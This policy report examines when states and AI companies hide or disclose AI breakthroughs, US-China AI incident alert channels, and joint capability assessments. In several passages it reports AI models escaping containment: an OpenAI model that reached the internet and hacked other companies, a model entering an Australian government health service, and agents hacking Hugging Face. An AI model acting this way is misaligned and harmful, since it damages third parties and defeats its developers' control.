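In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life on Earth if anyone attacks it, but doesn't tell the Americans in time. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses the film to explain a real difficulty, which is that some capabilities, unlike tanks, stop working once the enemy knows about them. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret because the Soviets might respond by making their submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually told Moscow, and the Americans needed years to recover even part of the ability.

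A secret capability can't deter anyone, and a rival may not believe an unproven claim to have one. Proving the claim may show the rival how to defeat the capability. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, find that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it by other means and if the adversary might struggle to counter it.

Two cases from the 1980s show why a state might reveal one capability but hide another. After the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States released intercepted Soviet radio messages to prove that Moscow was lying. The release was less risky because the United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications. The Americans allegedly also had a programme called CANOPY WING for interfering with Soviet command systems, including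 those for nuclear forces. They kept it secret, apparently because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily.

The same considerations suggest that a state would treat different AI breakthroughs differently.

| Breakthrough | Could the holder replace it? | Could a rival counter it quickly? | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed flaws in a rival's military networks | Only by finding new flaws | Yes, by repairing them | Conceal |
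| A much cheaper training method | Probably not | Yes, if it learns the method | Show the results, hide the method |
| A large increase in compute | Yes, with money and time | No | Reveal |

The middle row resembles what the United States did with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let the Soviets learn that the technology worked but fed them misleading details about how it worked. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends this approach, and adds that a completely secret weapon may perform badly because nobody has practised with it under realistic conditions. A government's own planners would also not know about such a weapon. Green and Long quote an American wargamer who called such capabilities "magic pixie dust", because players have to trust that they exist and will work.

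### Bluffing about progress

States sometimes pretend to have capabilities they lack, as Khrushchev did with his missiles. Iraq's obstruction of inspectors before 2003 had a similar effect, since it suggested a much larger weapons programme than the country had. Schram thinks Saddam Hussein took this risk partly because the United States had answered similar behaviour in 1998 with four days of bombing. Saddam could reasonably expect another limited attack.

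A bluff can also lead a rival to waste money. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes how a state can reveal just enough about a capability to make competitors spend on defences against something they only partly understand. AI companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate, because investors pay for progress. Outsiders can test a released model, but they will find it much harder to check claims about an internal one.

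The safety of a bluff depends on what it makes the rival believe. A state that convincingly claims to have finished a decisive weapon may deter an attack, but a state that seems a year away from finishing one invites a preventive attack. Saddam Hussein's Iraq appeared to be in the second position, although it didn't have much of a weapons programme.

### When silence gives a secret away

Economists have an argument that nobody could hide a breakthrough for long. Suppose five laboratories have unreleased models that are 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 months ahead of their public ones, and each wants a nervous government to think its hidden lead is small. The first laboratory proves that it has no lead. The other four have an average lead of 7.5 months, so the laboratory with a 3-month lead will look better if it discloses too. The laboratories with 6-month and 9-month leads then disclose one after the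 other, for the same reason. Only the laboratory with a 12-month lead is still silent, so everyone can infer that its lead is the largest.

This is the unravelling argument. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) states its main conditions, which are that others can verify what the discloser shows them and that disclosure costs little. Outsiders must also know that there is something to disclose. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) traces this condition to papers from the 1980s, which showed that people with bad news can hide among those who have no news.

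Suppose each of the five laboratories has an even chance of having evidence that the government would accept. A laboratory without such evidence has to stay silent, however small its lead. If the laboratories with leads of 9 and 12 months also stay silent when they have evidence, the average lead among silent laboratories is about 7.3 months. Silence then makes both leads look smaller than they are, so neither laboratory has a reason to disclose.

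Breakthroughs fit this exception well. Most laboratories have no breakthrough to reveal in a given month, and it is very hard to prove that you haven't discovered something. If 90 of 100 silent laboratories have nothing to hide, the other ten can stay silent with fairly little risk of suspicion.

Disclosure can also be costly. Bertomeu and colleagues assume that only the discloser knows the cost, and show that a cost doesn't always stop unravelling. But it does give a laboratory's silence a possible innocent explanation, since the laboratory might only be protecting a trade secret. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) gives another reason for silence. If a cautious firm doesn't know what its audience wants to hear, it will tend to disclose middling information and withhold extreme information. An AI company's audience includes investors who would welcome a breakthrough and governments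 that would fear one.

People may also read too little into silence. In an experiment by Jin and colleagues with 324 people, one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either show it or hide it. The other player then guessed the number, and the first earned more if the guess was high. About 95% of those with a 4 or 5 showed it, but most of those with a 2 hid it. Hiding it earned them more because the guessers tended to guess too high. Players came to behave as the theory predicts only when they switched roles and learned the true number after every round. Governments may not get such quick feedback, since it can take decades to find out what a silent rival was hiding.

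### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a government that reveals a breakthrough faces a 10% chance of attack, and one that is caught hiding it faces a 30% chance. If d is the probability of detection, hiding is safer when

0.3d < 0.1,

so a rival has to detect more than one hidden breakthrough in three to make openness the safer choice.

Other gains from secrecy raise this bar, by an amount that depends on how much extra risk of attack the government would accept for them. If it would accept 5 percentage points, it will hide the breakthrough whenever 0.3d < 0.15, which raises the bar to one in two.

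| Situation | Detection needed before openness is the better choice |
|---|---|
| No other gain from secrecy | 33% |
| Other gains worth 5 points of risk | 50% |
| Other gains worth 20 points | 100% |
| Gains worth 5 points, and a 60% chance of attack if caught | 25% |
| Gains worth 5 points, and a 2% chance of attack after revealing | 23% |

In the third row, only perfect detection would be enough. The last two rows show that making it safer to be honest can work about as well as doubling the danger of getting caught, without anyone having to threaten more attacks.

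Heavier penalties can even backfire. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studies sellers who must pay damages if buyers catch them withholding an estimate of an asset's value, and finds that sellers disclose less often when the damages or the chance of getting caught go up. A likely reason is that buyers who can claim damages later worry less about a seller's silence and pay more for the asset. A government can't claim damages for a lost war, but it might also worry too little about a rival's silence if it assumed that no rival would dare to cheat.

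The example also leaves out the risk that rivals will attack before they detect a hidden breakthrough. Debs and Monteiro (2014) explain this risk in *Known Unknowns*. When everyone can see an attempt to gain a large military advantage, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace lasts. But a state that can hide the attempt may be tempted to finish it in secret and present its rivals with the result. Because the rivals know this, they may attack without conclusive evidence. For instance, a government that would lose 10 from a rival's breakthrough and 3 from attacking expects to lose less by attacking once it puts the chance of a breakthrough above 30%, even if its inspectors have found nothing.

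States with nothing to hide can therefore suffer because others could hide something. This is partly what happened to Iraq in 2003. Suspicion also makes secrecy less attractive. If silence alone brings a 3% chance of attack, the threshold in the first row of the table falls from 33% to about 26%.

*Peaceful Uncertainty* is more hopeful. It finds that models predict too many wars when they assume states can foresee shifts in power, which states actually have to estimate from what they know of past and present capabilities. The two findings are compatible, because a government unsure how fast a rival is improving may well wait, but one that suspects a particular secret project has more reason to act.

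### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union kept a biological weapons programme going for nearly two decades after promising to give it up. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing and possessing such weapons but did not provide for routine inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. After signing the convention, Soviet leaders expanded their work on anthrax, plague and smallpox, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other medical products. The programme employed tens of thousands of people.

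This fits the threshold example because both the chance of detection and the penalty were low. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found that explanation plausible. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme's scale. The American and British governments mostly pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and nobody attacked the Soviet Union over the programme. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

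Secrecy probably also kept the weapons useful, since an enemy who knew which germs to expect could have stocked the right vaccines and antibiotics. But the arsenal was a poor deterrent because Moscow denied having it.

The case also shows that when a country can't prove it has ended a weapons programme, the suspicion can help justify a rival's. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, but many Soviet scientists believed it was continuing in secret. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he changed his mind only after visiting American sites in December 1991. By then, the supposed American programme had helped to justify the Soviet one for years.

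Insiders were a weak safeguard. If 1,000 people had understood the programme's purpose, each with a 1% chance of exposing it in any year, there should have been about 150 disclosures in 15 years. No insider revealed the programme's scale until 1989. A closed state can evidently keep a secret among far more people than a 1% risk would suggest, which matters for any AI agreement that relies on whistleblowers in China.

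The Soviet case is mainly evidence of how easily a state can hide military research inside a civilian industry, as a state might do with AI. It is weaker evidence about fear of attack, because Moscow already had enough nuclear weapons to deter one.

### What AI companies hide, and from whom

An AI company can hide a breakthrough from its own government, from the public or from a foreign state. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that domestic regulators can't demand information about a system they don't know exists. California's SB 53 requires companies to send the state quarterly summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use. But according to IFP, a Washington think tank, neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which an internal model reached the open internet and hacked into other companies'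 systems.

The public knows even less, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists internally deployed systems among the subjects on which outsiders are least informed. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety work and other preparations before it released GPT-4. Secrecy may well increase as models get better at research. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. The interviewees also named pressures toward disclosure, including leaks, the need for revenue and the industry's habit of boasting.

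A foreign government knows only what is public and what its spies can find. Telling only the US government about a breakthrough does nothing to reassure China, and may alarm it further, since a model known only to a company and the US government looks more like a weapon.

Companies often choose partial disclosure. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all showed METR their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out. That option probably made it easier for companies to agree to take part, but it also removed the pressure to disclose that arises when outsiders treat a company's absence as a sign that it is hiding something.

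Claude Mythos is the best-known case of partial disclosure. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that the model had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model to the public (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic had already used Mythos widely inside the company. Anthropic then gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, which grew to 150 members in 15 countries, so that they could repair their systems first. A government that wanted to exploit the flaws would have kept them secret so that nobody would repair them.

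*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models this choice as a game between a defender and an attacker. When the defender gets the new model first, the frequency of attacks falls from 0.34 to 0.26. The paper calibrated its game with estimates from a panel of language models, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact figures.

Glasswing included no Chinese institutions, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Beijing learned that an American company had a powerful hacking tool but could not examine it or use it to repair Chinese networks. The announcement still seems to have done some good, because MacCarthy and Schonander call it the turning point in the movement to restart talks between the two countries on AI risks. If Beijing had found out about Mythos from a spy, it would have had more reason to suspect an attack.

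Anthropic also learned that openness about a model could lead to government restrictions. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against dangerous uses. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5, but in July it was still limiting Mythos 5 to approved American users. Another company might decide to say less about its next model.

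### Making it safer to tell

Whistleblower protection makes a hidden breakthrough more likely to be detected. SB 53 covers employees who reasonably believe that their company is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the law, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would add federal protection. A breakthrough need not look like wrongdoing, so a useful law would also protect employees who report that their company has failed to declare a model. Such laws mainly help the company's own government learn of a breakthrough, since an engineer who took the same news to a foreign embassy would risk prosecution as a spy.

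Safe disclosure makes honesty less risky. In American aviation, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. Regulators could likewise promise an AI company that they would not fine it for declaring a new capability or force it to publish its methods. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the public a summary and sending sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties. But no government can credibly promise to ignore a declaration that frightens it, so the most it can offer is to treat a company that comes forward better than one caught hiding a capability.

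Reporting deadlines do the most to make the unravelling argument hold. If every laboratory has to file a report by a certain date, even when it has nothing to declare, silence is no longer normal. A laboratory with a secret must either reveal it or make a false statement that a later test or a whistleblower could expose. Charnock and colleagues propose reporting test scores after each major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to report its August model's scores before December.

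IFP describes two bills in Congress that would require some reporting. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover even internal models that can, without prompting, greatly speed up AI research. The FRONTIER Act would require regular confidential reports to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from internal use. IFP supports these requirements but does not want the law to force companies to publish their broader research metrics.

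Amodei had suggested that a laboratory wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build a better one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes a much stricter rule: the company would first have to release the model to the public for at least 90 days. Foreign governments would then see the model too, as they would not if the company only reported it confidentially to Washington. But the rule would have forced Anthropic either to release Mythos before defenders had repaired their systems or to stop using it to build its successor.

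No deadline for declaring models would reveal a new training method that a laboratory had discovered but not yet used. The declaration form could also include a question about large gains in training efficiency, which a laboratory could answer with a percentage without explaining the method. A false answer would be hard to disprove until the laboratory used the method, but employees who knew about the discovery would know that their company had lied.

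## Alert lines: what the United States and China have agreed to tell each other

A government learns what a laboratory in a rival country has told its regulator only if someone passes the information on. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for sharing some of this information, covering "incidents" that involve AI.

A state can notify another state of an event, or the other state can observe it for itself, for example with a satellite. A notice can arrive before there is anything to see, and the sender can explain why the event is happening, which a photograph can't show. But the receiving state learns from a notice only what the sender decides to tell it.

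### What the Cold War lines carried

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, officials in Washington needed about half a day to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to connect their capitals by teleprinter, and two later agreements required each side to report certain events to the other.

| Agreement | What calls for a message | When |
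|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Whatever a leader considers an emergency | Whenever the leader chooses |
| Nuclear accidents, 1971 | An unexplained or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk war, or unidentified objects on a missile warning system | Immediately |
| Missile launches, 1988 | Any launch of a long-range ballistic missile from land or from a submarine | At least 24 hours before |

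These lines were most useful for explaining things the other side could see and might misread. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American carrier planes were flying to the area to investigate. Soviet ships were watching the American fleet, and an unexplained launch could have worried them.

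A notice also has to reach the right people. In January 1995, Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a research rocket, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. The crews thought the rocket might be an American missile, and aides brought Boris Yeltsin the briefcase he could have used to order a nuclear strike.

### One agreement, two descriptions

After the presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced that they had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that the United States had issued no similar statement, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had mentioned the idea.

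Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he didn't explain how it would work (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). China's commerce ministry described the talks as the first AI dialogue and said they took place under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

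Xi visited Washington later that week, and both governments then announced the dialogue and the incident channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the line a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The White House also said the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. But *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, used only "artificial intelligence". Xinhua was still making the distinction in November, when it described Xi as talking about AI and Trump as talking about "super intelligence".

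The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" (SI) for AI in general, whereas researchers usually mean AI far beyond human ability. An official using the researchers' definition could therefore argue that no "SI incident" can happen yet. This is unlikely to cause trouble while both governments want the channel to work, but a binding duty to report would need a term that both define the same way.

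### What happened in November

Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech on 10 November. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of them, and to be able to alert each other directly to a serious incident. China's public summary did not list those subjects, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

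On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Washington announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Xiao, of Tsinghua University, had advised against this kind of timing. The meeting lasted about an hour. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition".

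The next day, Bessent described a more specific agreement between the two presidents, that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account has Xi saying more generally that the countries should communicate about AI's risks and keep AI under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). It includes no joint military pledge and does not mention the dialogue or the channel. On 28 November, Udinmwen pointed out that neither side had explained how the pledge would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

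Both governments had promised another exchange under the dialogue by the end of November. By 17 November they had not announced a date, and neither appears to have reported a separate session since. They may count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, since Bessent had said that the meeting would advance the dialogue, or officials may have met privately. The known results are a loose commitment to guardrails and a military pledge that only the American side has described. There is no public sign that the incident channel is working yet. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

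### Who would answer, and what they would do

The governments have not said who will staff the channel. The 1988 launch notices went through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union had set up the year before and staffed day and night. An official who receives an AI alert would need to understand its technical content and be able to wake someone with the power to act.

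It is hard to find one office with both technical expertise and the authority to act, a problem that Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the "expertise-authority gap". In Washington, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows most about testing frontier models, but it can't block a release and can test models only when companies agree. In April, the White House pushed out the center's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. The president listens to Treasury Secretary Bessent, but Bessent has a small staff and his department has not traditionally done much work on AI. China has a similar problem because several ministries, the security services and the army are all involved, and no agency is clearly responsible for judging the dangers of frontier AI.

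The two militaries may also have their own line. In September the governments agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If an AI agent broke into a missile warning network, officials would have to know which line to use, or send consistent messages on both.

The governments also have not said what should follow an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria and an understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. If Washington told Beijing that an American model had escaped and might be attacking Chinese power companies, Beijing might want the model's technical details to defend itself, but the American developer might regard them as trade secrets. The 1971 agreement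 offers a partial template. It required a state whose nuclear weapon was involved in an accident to do everything it could to make the weapon harmless, and it allowed either side to ask the other for information about an unexplained nuclear incident.

### Would OpenAI's pause have counted?

On 20 September, the day Bessent described the American proposal to reporters, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The pause lasted until 1 October and was still in effect when Trump and Xi agreed to the channel. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said it now runs frontier training without live internet access and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

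It is unclear whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing about the event. The American proposal of 20 September covered threats to national security, and limited internet access is not necessarily one. Bessent's later phrase, a "serious incident", could include the event, since OpenAI stopped work for eleven days in response.

OpenAI had two other incidents that summer. In June, during an internal exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, though OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. In July, about 700 of its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The table applies three possible reporting rules to these cases and to a breakthrough in which nothing goes wrong.

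| Event | A model escapes its developer's control | A model enters the other country's systems | A model reaches an agreed score in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian health statistics, June | Report | Don't report | Depends on the model |
| Hugging Face, July | Report | Probably don't report | Depends on the model |
| OpenAI's pause, September | Probably report | Report only if it reached China | Depends on the model |
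| A breakthrough without an accident | Don't report | Don't report | Report, once someone has tested the model |

Beijing would have received three alerts about one company in four months under the first rule, and possibly none under the second. It would not have learned of a breakthrough under either rule. "Incident" is a poor word for a breakthrough, because nothing has gone wrong when researchers find a much better training method and it works as they hoped.

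The 1988 agreement is a better template for breakthroughs because it covered launches that went to plan. An AI version could require notice when a model reaches an agreed level in tests, or before a company lets a model run most of its research. But a state would often have good reasons to keep quiet about an AI breakthrough, because announcing it would give up a real secret. Announcing a missile launch gave little away, since the other side's satellites and radar would probably have seen the launch anyway.

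The US government also can't report an incident it doesn't know about, and Lim and Kok point out that the plan gives private companies no role. Even if OpenAI's September incident had met California's definition of a critical one, the pause could have ended before the state's 15-day reporting deadline, and the report would have gone to the state government, not the federal one. A fast international line needs an even faster domestic line from companies to the federal government.

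The channel might be more useful for preventing false alarms. In the earlier example of a government monitoring its rival, 45 of the 105 alarms were false. Suppose the rival used the channel to explain 30 of those 45 in advance, for instance by announcing that a new data centre was for ordinary cloud computing. That would leave 15 false alarms and 60 real ones, so the chance that an alarm meant a hidden breakthrough would rise from 57% to 80%. This works only if the government can check the explanations, because a rival that was hiding a breakthrough would also send reassuring notices.

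### The Geneva talks of 2024

The two governments had tried an AI dialogue once before, in a single round of talks in Geneva in May 2024. The two sides came to discuss different subjects, as the Western and Soviet-bloc delegations had at the 1958 Geneva conference on surprise attack. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology.

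That November, Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society calls this the only concrete AI understanding the countries had reached before the 2026 talks. The Geneva channel lapsed after Trump took office. Asia Society thinks this was mainly because the general diplomats and White House staff who ran it had too little technical knowledge or authority. That may have contributed, but a new president could just as easily have dropped a channel run by engineers.

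The 2026 dialogue has more powerful leaders than the Geneva talks did. Bessent and He lead their sides, according to 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, and can speak for their presidents with more authority. But they also run the trade negotiations. If those collapse over chips or rare earths, the AI talks could easily collapse too, just when the two governments most need to talk.

### Is a vague line better than none?

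Past crises support scepticism about alert lines. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, thinks an alert system is easily achievable, but he doubts that the two governments will use it well and expects it to do little to reduce competition.

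Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University replies that the two sides can set up an alert system before they trust each other, as long as they accept that some accidents could hurt both. He would start by naming contacts, sorting incidents into classes and agreeing on emergency procedures. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, as summarised by EconoTimes, also suggests starting small, by sharing non-sensitive technical information.

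Regular contact may matter more than the wording of the first agreement. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, call for "a habit of talking". A Chinese official who has dealt with the same American every week for a year is more likely to answer a call at night and to notice if something sounds wrong. Regular contact would help with the more ordinary problem of officials who don't know whom to call or what an alert means. It wouldn't help if Beijing had ordered its officials not to answer, as it may have done in past crises.

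Operators of the Cold War hotline tested it every hour, often by sending passages of literature. The United States and China could test the AI channel with more useful messages. Each month, they could exchange reports on an incident that was already public, such as the one in Australia, and compare how serious each thought it was, which would soon show whether they meant the same thing by "serious".

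## Assessments of AI progress that rivals could both trust

A joint assessment is an estimate of AI capabilities from a body or procedure that rival states both accept. For the United States and China, it would cover how capable the most advanced AI systems are, how far apart the two countries are and how fast each is progressing. American and Chinese officials would be doing the same thing on a small scale if they compared how serious they thought an AI incident was.

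### What a common estimate would add

Intelligence agencies already make such estimates, but each works alone and has good reason to plan for the worst. Suppose American analysts think China's best unreleased model is 2 to 10 months behind America's, and Chinese analysts think it is 6 to 24 months behind. Washington then prepares for a gap of 2 months and Beijing for a gap of 24. If both accepted an estimate of 6 to 10 months, which lies within both ranges, each could drop its worst case. A national estimate can also be badly wrong with nobody outside to correct it, as American estimates of a missile gap with the Soviet Union were.

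Better spying would not replace a joint assessment. Chassang and Padro i Miquel showed that two sides with nearly perfect private information can still be nervous, because neither knows what the other has concluded. When both governments accept the same report, each at least knows what the other has read. An official who wanted to act on a more frightening estimate would have to explain to colleagues why the joint one was wrong.

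Officials in both capitals would have to believe the estimate of AI progress. They would want enough of their own experts among the authors that the other side couldn't outvote them, and they would want both sides to agree on the methods before seeing any results. The assessors would need to test unreleased models, and the laboratories would need to be confident that their secrets would not leak. Assessors who disagreed with the conclusion should be free to publish their reasons, because suspicious officials will wonder what a unanimous report left out.

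### Two panels of scientists

Governments asked for the International AI Safety Report, a shared review of the science, at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. China was among the roughly 30 countries and organisations that backed that edition. The United States backed the first edition in 2025 but declined to back the second. The report mostly summarises published research, and its writers have no right to enter a laboratory. They publish it yearly, and in 2025 they began adding short updates because the field was moving too fast for an annual report.

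The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members include two Americans and two Chinese, who serve as individuals. Its mandate covers only non-military AI. The United States was one of two countries that voted against the members' appointment in February 2026. Xinhua, China's state news agency, covered the panel's first findings respectfully in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), but that is not an official endorsement.

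Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of developing countries, describes the panel's design in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have more say over the panel, but richer countries strongly opposed this. The panel ended up independent of governments, with few rules about how it should work. Oweke doubts that it can stay independent of industry, and the Chinese government might reasonably share that doubt, since four members have their main jobs at large American technology companies.

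The panel also relies on existing research. It published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, and its next annual report is due in time for a meeting in May 2027. According to *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, the panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, AI would be handling tasks 2.7 to 5.7 times as complex by the next report, a range wide enough to support both optimistic and pessimistic forecasts.

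The panel can move faster when it has to. On 21 September, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it issued a brief on the incident. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes the brief as an "advance unedited version". Such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

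### Governments that test together

A network of government AI institutes comes closer to the practical work of assessing AI jointly. It had ten founding members in 2024, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, but not China. In late 2025 it renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have run joint exercises, including one on whether AI agents leak sensitive information when people instruct them in different languages.

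These exercises have focused as much on testing methods as on the models. Two teams can give the same model the same questions and get different scores because one allowed it more time or more attempts. American and Chinese testers would have to settle such details before they could interpret any disagreement about results.

The American and British institutes went further in late 2024, when they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their public release. But the two countries are close allies and the companies consented to the tests, and no comparable arrangement includes China.

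| | United States and China in 2026 | Access to unreleased models | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | China backs it, the United States does not | No right of access | Yearly, with short updates |
| UN panel | Two experts from each; Washington opposed the appointments | No right of access | Yearly; its first brief took about two months |
| Network of government institutes | The United States is a founding member, China is not | Sometimes, through members' own deals with companies | Months for each exercise |

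The UN panel on AI includes both Americans and Chinese, but it has no access to work inside AI laboratories. China has not taken part in the joint tests that governments have run on unreleased models.

### Putting a number on the frontier

Any joint assessment would need an agreed way to measure progress. According to Epoch AI, a single benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks, usually becomes too easy within one to three years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines many benchmarks, using a statistical method that examiners developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

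The method that Epoch AI uses estimates a capability, C, for each model and a difficulty, D, for each benchmark. It also estimates how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability, which the formula below calls α. A model's expected score is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α(C − D))).

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 160 and α is 0.1. A model rated 160 should score 50%, one rated 174 should score 80%, one rated 188 should score 94%, and one rated 202 should score over 98%. Each step is 14 points, but the last one raises the score by only about 4 percentage points, so this benchmark can no longer distinguish the best models well and the index has to rely on harder benchmarks.

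In November 2026 Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point jump equals about four months of progress at that rate. Two governments could track such a score without learning how the model was trained.

Because the index is a single number, a model that became much better only at hacking might barely raise it, even though a rival government would care mostly about hacking. The index also doesn't cover models that Epoch AI can't test or measure how many copies of a model a company can afford to run.

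Another problem is that the scale's spacing comes from the statistical model, as with IQ, so the step from 160 to 174 may not be as large in practice as the step from 130 to 144. Washington and Beijing could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the pace of progress had doubled.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 is the best available example of what a joint assessor would have to do. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that it also saw forecasts for a future model. METR took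 no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This finding applies only to well-specified tasks, and the main public evidence for it is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| What METR measured | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
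| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable ways to do the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR suggests two reasons for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

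Mowshowitz notes that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed. A joint assessment without access to unreleased models might have reached that more reassuring conclusion.

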